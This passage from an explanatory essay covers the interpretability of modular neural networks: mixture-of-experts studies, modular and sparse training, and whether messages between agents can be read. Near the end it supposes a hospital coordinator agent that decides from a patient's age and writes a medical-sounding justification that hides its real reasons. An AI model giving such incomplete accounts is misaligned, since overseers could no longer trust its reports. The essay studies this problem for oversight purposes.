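Faithfulness doesn't always reduce accuracy. For questions about written passages, Subramanian and colleagues used automatic rules to work out what some modules should output, and also trained the modules on those outputs. The modules' error fell from 11.2 to 6.5, while the score for final answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The extra training also helped with new kinds of question. A model that had learned from questions about maximums scored 78.3 on questions about minimums and similar comparisons, up from 32.3 without the extra training. With pictures, however, the least faithful network tended to generalise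 best.

These networks are small and old, but training any modular system only on final results creates the same incentive. End-to-end training can correct a mismatch between a car's detector and its tracker by letting each module compensate for the other. It can also let one module take over another's job, so that the engineers' diagram no longer correctly labels what each module does.

### Whether experts have recognisable jobs

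The experts in a mixture of experts aren't labeled by function, so researchers have to work out what each one does. This is usually difficult in neural networks because of superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by making each neuron respond to several unrelated ones. Because a mixture of experts uses only a few experts for each token, each of its neurons might respond to fewer unrelated concepts.

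*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) tested whether mixtures of experts are easier to interpret than ordinary models, using 12 models and 58 concepts, such as parts of speech and features of computer code. For each concept, the researchers looked for a single neuron whose activity showed whether the concept was present. They often found a nearly perfect one in mixtures of experts, while ordinary models usually needed several neurons. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than a related ordinary model that uses seven times as many. Neurons also matched individual concepts more closely in models that used a smaller share of their experts for each token.

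The method favors mixtures of experts to some extent. Herbst and colleagues searched every expert in every layer for the best result, which gave these models more chances to produce a good neuron. They also tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent it, which were therefore already partly sorted.

Herbst and colleagues then tried to describe whole experts. A language model read the 20 passages in which an expert had the strongest effect and wrote a one-sentence label. A second model used the label to distinguish new passages that activated the expert from passages that activated other experts. Most labels scored above 0.8 out of 1. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and another completes the names of Iranian provinces and districts. They conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects like biology.

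Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached a different conclusion by studying all the tokens that an expert receives. Their method, also called RouterInterp, uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the list has 131,072 features, of which at most about 128 are active for a typical token. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as the names of spices. The method has four steps:

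1. For each expert, estimate how much each feature contributes to the router's choice of that expert, and keep the 45 most important features.
2. For each of these features, collect passages in which the router chose the expert and others in which the feature was active but the router didn't choose it.
3. Have a language model (Claude Sonnet 5) compare the passages and describe when the router uses the expert.
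4. Have another model (GPT-5.6 Luna) use the description to pick out the passages that involve the expert from a new set of 100, of which 15 do.

The table gives the average F1 score, which is high only if a description finds most of the right passages without picking many wrong ones.

| Basis for predicting when an expert is active | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.492 | 0.602 |
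| Herbst and colleagues' method | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| A list of the expert's 100 most common tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| Answering yes every time | 0.261 | 0.261 |

RouterInterp is clearly the best of these methods, but its descriptions of experts are still rough. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions matched 64 percent of the passages that involved a given expert, and more than half of the passages they matched did not involve that expert.

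To test whether each expert has a single subject, Lasy and colleagues sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning and counted how many groups each expert's 20 most predictive features fell into. The count would be one if every expert had a single subject, and about 16.6 if features were assigned at random. The average was 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. Expecting one group is a little strict, since a broad subject like medicine could cover several. But some combinations are hard to explain as one subject. For example, one expert handles both instructions to a C compiler and the names of herbs and spices.

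Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might produce such experts. The first is interference. Recipes rarely contain C code, so an expert can learn both, whereas two medical topics often appear together and would interfere with each other. The second is load balancing. If a batch of training text is mostly about law, the balancing penalty pushes the router to spread the legal tokens over all the experts, so none can specialise in law.

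Both reasons are theoretical, and the second seems weaker for OLMoE, whose batches of 4 million tokens should cover many subjects. The second reason does fit the results for EMO, which balanced its load across many documents and stayed accurate with most of its experts removed. But EMO also gave each document its own pool of experts, so the balancing may not explain why it stayed accurate.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Herbst and colleagues describe what an expert does when its effect is strongest, which may be only one of its functions. Their test also had equal numbers of right and wrong passages, so answering yes every time would have scored 0.67. An expert can have one neuron specific to spices and another specific to C code, so its neurons can be easy to interpret even if the expert has no single purpose.

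The whole expert matters more to someone who wants to change a model, because deleting the expert that handles spices would also damage the model's handling of C code. This may be why switching off the Arabic experts in Cohere's Command A+ made its English worse as well. Models with far more experts may have routing that is easier to interpret, but Lasy and colleagues note that this takes more experts than is efficient.

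### Training a network to keep its parts separate

Developers can also reward a network for dividing itself into parts. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the neurons in each layer into clusters and measure

$$C = \frac{\text{sum of squared weights within clusters}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}$$

If $C$ is 1, the clusters don't interact. When the researchers' algorithm divided an ordinary image classifier in two as well as it could, $C$ was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. The researchers then added a reward for a high $C$ to the training loss. Trained this way, a small transformer learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock) perfectly, with every part of it completely divided into clusters.

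Separate clusters don't necessarily have separate functions. In an early version of their paper, Golechha and colleagues reported that clusters in an image classifier did specialise. One of the four could recognise deer almost by itself, and the network failed to recognise deer without it. But in what appears to be a later version, covering more language models, they report that clustered models show no more task specialisation than ordinary ones. The clustered models did have smaller circuits, meaning that a given task required fewer of the network's connections. So training can produce parts that meet Simon's criterion of weak interaction but have no function a person would recognise.

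Other researchers have borrowed a constraint from the brain, where longer connections use more energy and material. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) gives every neuron a position in space and penalises connections in proportion to their length, which encourages neurons that work together to sit close together. It also swaps neurons' positions during training to shorten the connections further. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends the idea to reinforcement learning and adds ways to find the resulting modules and work out what they do.

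*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a method that lets developers decide in advance where a network will learn something. Normally, each training example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes so that, for instance, documents about viruses update only one chosen region of the network. If this works, developers know where to look for that knowledge and can remove it by deleting the region. However, somebody has to label the relevant documents first, and knowing where a network stores its knowledge of viruses doesn't explain how it uses that knowledge.

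The most detailed explanations have come from networks with very few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the network as they could while leaving it able to do the task.

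One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit for it has only 12 parts and nine connections:

1. Near the start of the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, attention uses the first signal to locate the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
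3. The copied signal makes the model write the matching mark.

Across the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss. The network could still do a task when the researchers froze everything outside that task's circuit, and did much worse when they removed only the circuit.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes, which is a stronger test of understanding. One model decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A longer list dilutes this average, so the researchers expected the model to close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

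These sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, for both training and use. The researchers have had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models to match the most capable models. Even though the circuits were small, the researchers took about a day to understand each of the three they studied closely.

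Some researchers hope to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with small translators between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other type.

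Understanding how a circuit performs one task does not explain what its parts do in other contexts. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to describe when single weights matter across all kinds of text. They set a weight to zero and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote short programs to identify the places where the weight mattered, such as after a verb like "shouted". A program passed if restoring the weight only in the places it identified undid at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 percent.

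Descriptions of when a weight matters held up in repeated tests on new text for 15 percent of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model. Two other models, one sparse and one ordinary, shared the same design and training text. The descriptions held up for 9.6 percent of nonzero weights in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the ordinary one. Sparsity made a large difference, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description. The descriptions also don't cover what a weight contributes.

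### Modules that nobody designed

Ordinary networks might also develop modules by themselves. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) found that trained networks often divide into clusters more easily than untrained ones. Because any uneven set of weights can form clusters by chance, the researchers also compared each network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. But a network that divides more easily than a random one may still not divide cleanly, as the score of 0.6 for Golechha and colleagues' image classifier shows.

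One theory is that modules develop when a network has to adapt to changes that affect only part of its task. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved tiny networks to recognise patterns on the left and right sides of a small grid. When the goal kept switching between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed a separate module for each side. A later attempt to reproduce this result mostly failed, although it didn't copy every detail of the original. Limiting the number of connections produced modules more reliably.

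Some researchers propose studying the interfaces between modules first, if large models do contain modules. They argue that two parts of a network can cooperate only if one sends information in a form the other can use, and that this form must stay consistent across inputs. Someone who worked out the format could then read every message that uses it. They compare this to decoding an unknown programming language, which takes a lot of work once but makes every program in that language readable. Changing a message might also have fewer side effects than changing weights.

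Billa found readable transcripts in the internal vectors of speech models, which provides some support for this proposal. But transcripts were already a familiar format to look for, and nobody knows what format a model would use to pass a plan from one part of itself to another.

The proposal also assumes that networks have reasonably clear boundaries, but even software written by people doesn't always have them. The database program MySQL contains a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables. The function runs in almost every query and works well. Years of small improvements can produce code like this, because the easiest fix is often to reuse whatever variable is available, and training a network may work in much the same way.

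### Whether readable messages explain the whole system

In systems made of separate models, the interfaces are easy to find and often readable. In *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI*, Luthra (2026) proposes a brain-inspired system in which a controller calls on specialist models, and argues that this lets people inspect the chain of reasoning. However, Luthra's experiment measured the stability of a language model's internal features, not how well people understood a system's decisions.

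Readable messages between agents can help people find faults. When two agents agreed on an impossible route through a maze, researchers could read the conversation and trace the mistake to one agent's misread map. If a single model had made the same mistake internally, they would have seen only the bad route.

However, the content of a message doesn't necessarily influence the model that receives it. In the *PACE* experiment, five agents improved when they debated evidence that had been divided among them, but messages about unrelated questions helped at least as much. The content of the debate may therefore have had little to do with the improvement, though a person reading it would naturally have credited the evidence the agents shared.

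Messages can also leave out the sender's reasons. Suppose the hospital's coordinator writes, "Nodule is stable, no follow-up needed." It might have decided this mainly because of the patient's age and then written a medical-sounding justification. Every statement in the message could still be true. The engineers would find the problem only if they changed the age and ran the case again.

The coordinator is usually the hardest part to understand, and it has the most influence over the result. In most of the systems described earlier, it is a general language model, so it has the same opacity that modular design was supposed to avoid. TRINITY's log can show which model the coordinator chose at each turn, and the Conductor's written plan lists what each model should do, but neither includes the coordinator's reasons.

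Engineers also can't understand the whole system just by understanding each module. In the example of the person pushing a bicycle, every module worked as specified, but the car still didn't brake. The number of possible interactions also grows quickly with the number of calls. A coordinator that makes 20 calls, each to one of ten modules, can make them in $10^{20}$ different sequences, and the content of the messages can vary as well.

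Drexler argues for modular systems partly on the grounds that defined interfaces make capabilities visible. The best defense of this argument is that a modular system can improve on a monolithic model without being completely transparent. If a specialist receives only a message, its answer can depend only on that message and on the specialist itself. A log of the messages is then a complete record of what the specialist was told, even if it omits the sender's reasons. A single model's chain of thought is not a complete record of what its later steps receive, because those steps can also use internal vectors from earlier ones.

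Engineers can rule out some explanations of a modular system's decision without understanding any of its models. If they never give the coordinator the patient's address, it can't base its decision on the address. They can also change one field in a message, run the rest of the system again and see whether the decision changes. With a monolithic model, they can change the input, but they can't easily change one intermediate conclusion and leave everything else alone.

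This is a good reply, but it works best for systems with narrow interfaces. A coordinator that reads the whole patient record could infer the address from the name of the family doctor. A long message in ordinary language can carry hints that its readers don't notice, and internal vectors can carry far more. Narrowing the interfaces makes the system easier to check but removes information it might need, such as the blurred edge of the nodule. A single scaled-up model can also provide some of the same benefit if it calls databases and calculators through logged interfaces.

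Researchers could test the claim by planting the same faults in a modular system and a monolithic model that are equally accurate and use equal compute, then measuring how often engineers find the cause and how long they take. Some faults should involve a module that has taken over another module's job, as `find` did with `filter`, because engineers who rely on the names in the log would then look in the wrong module.
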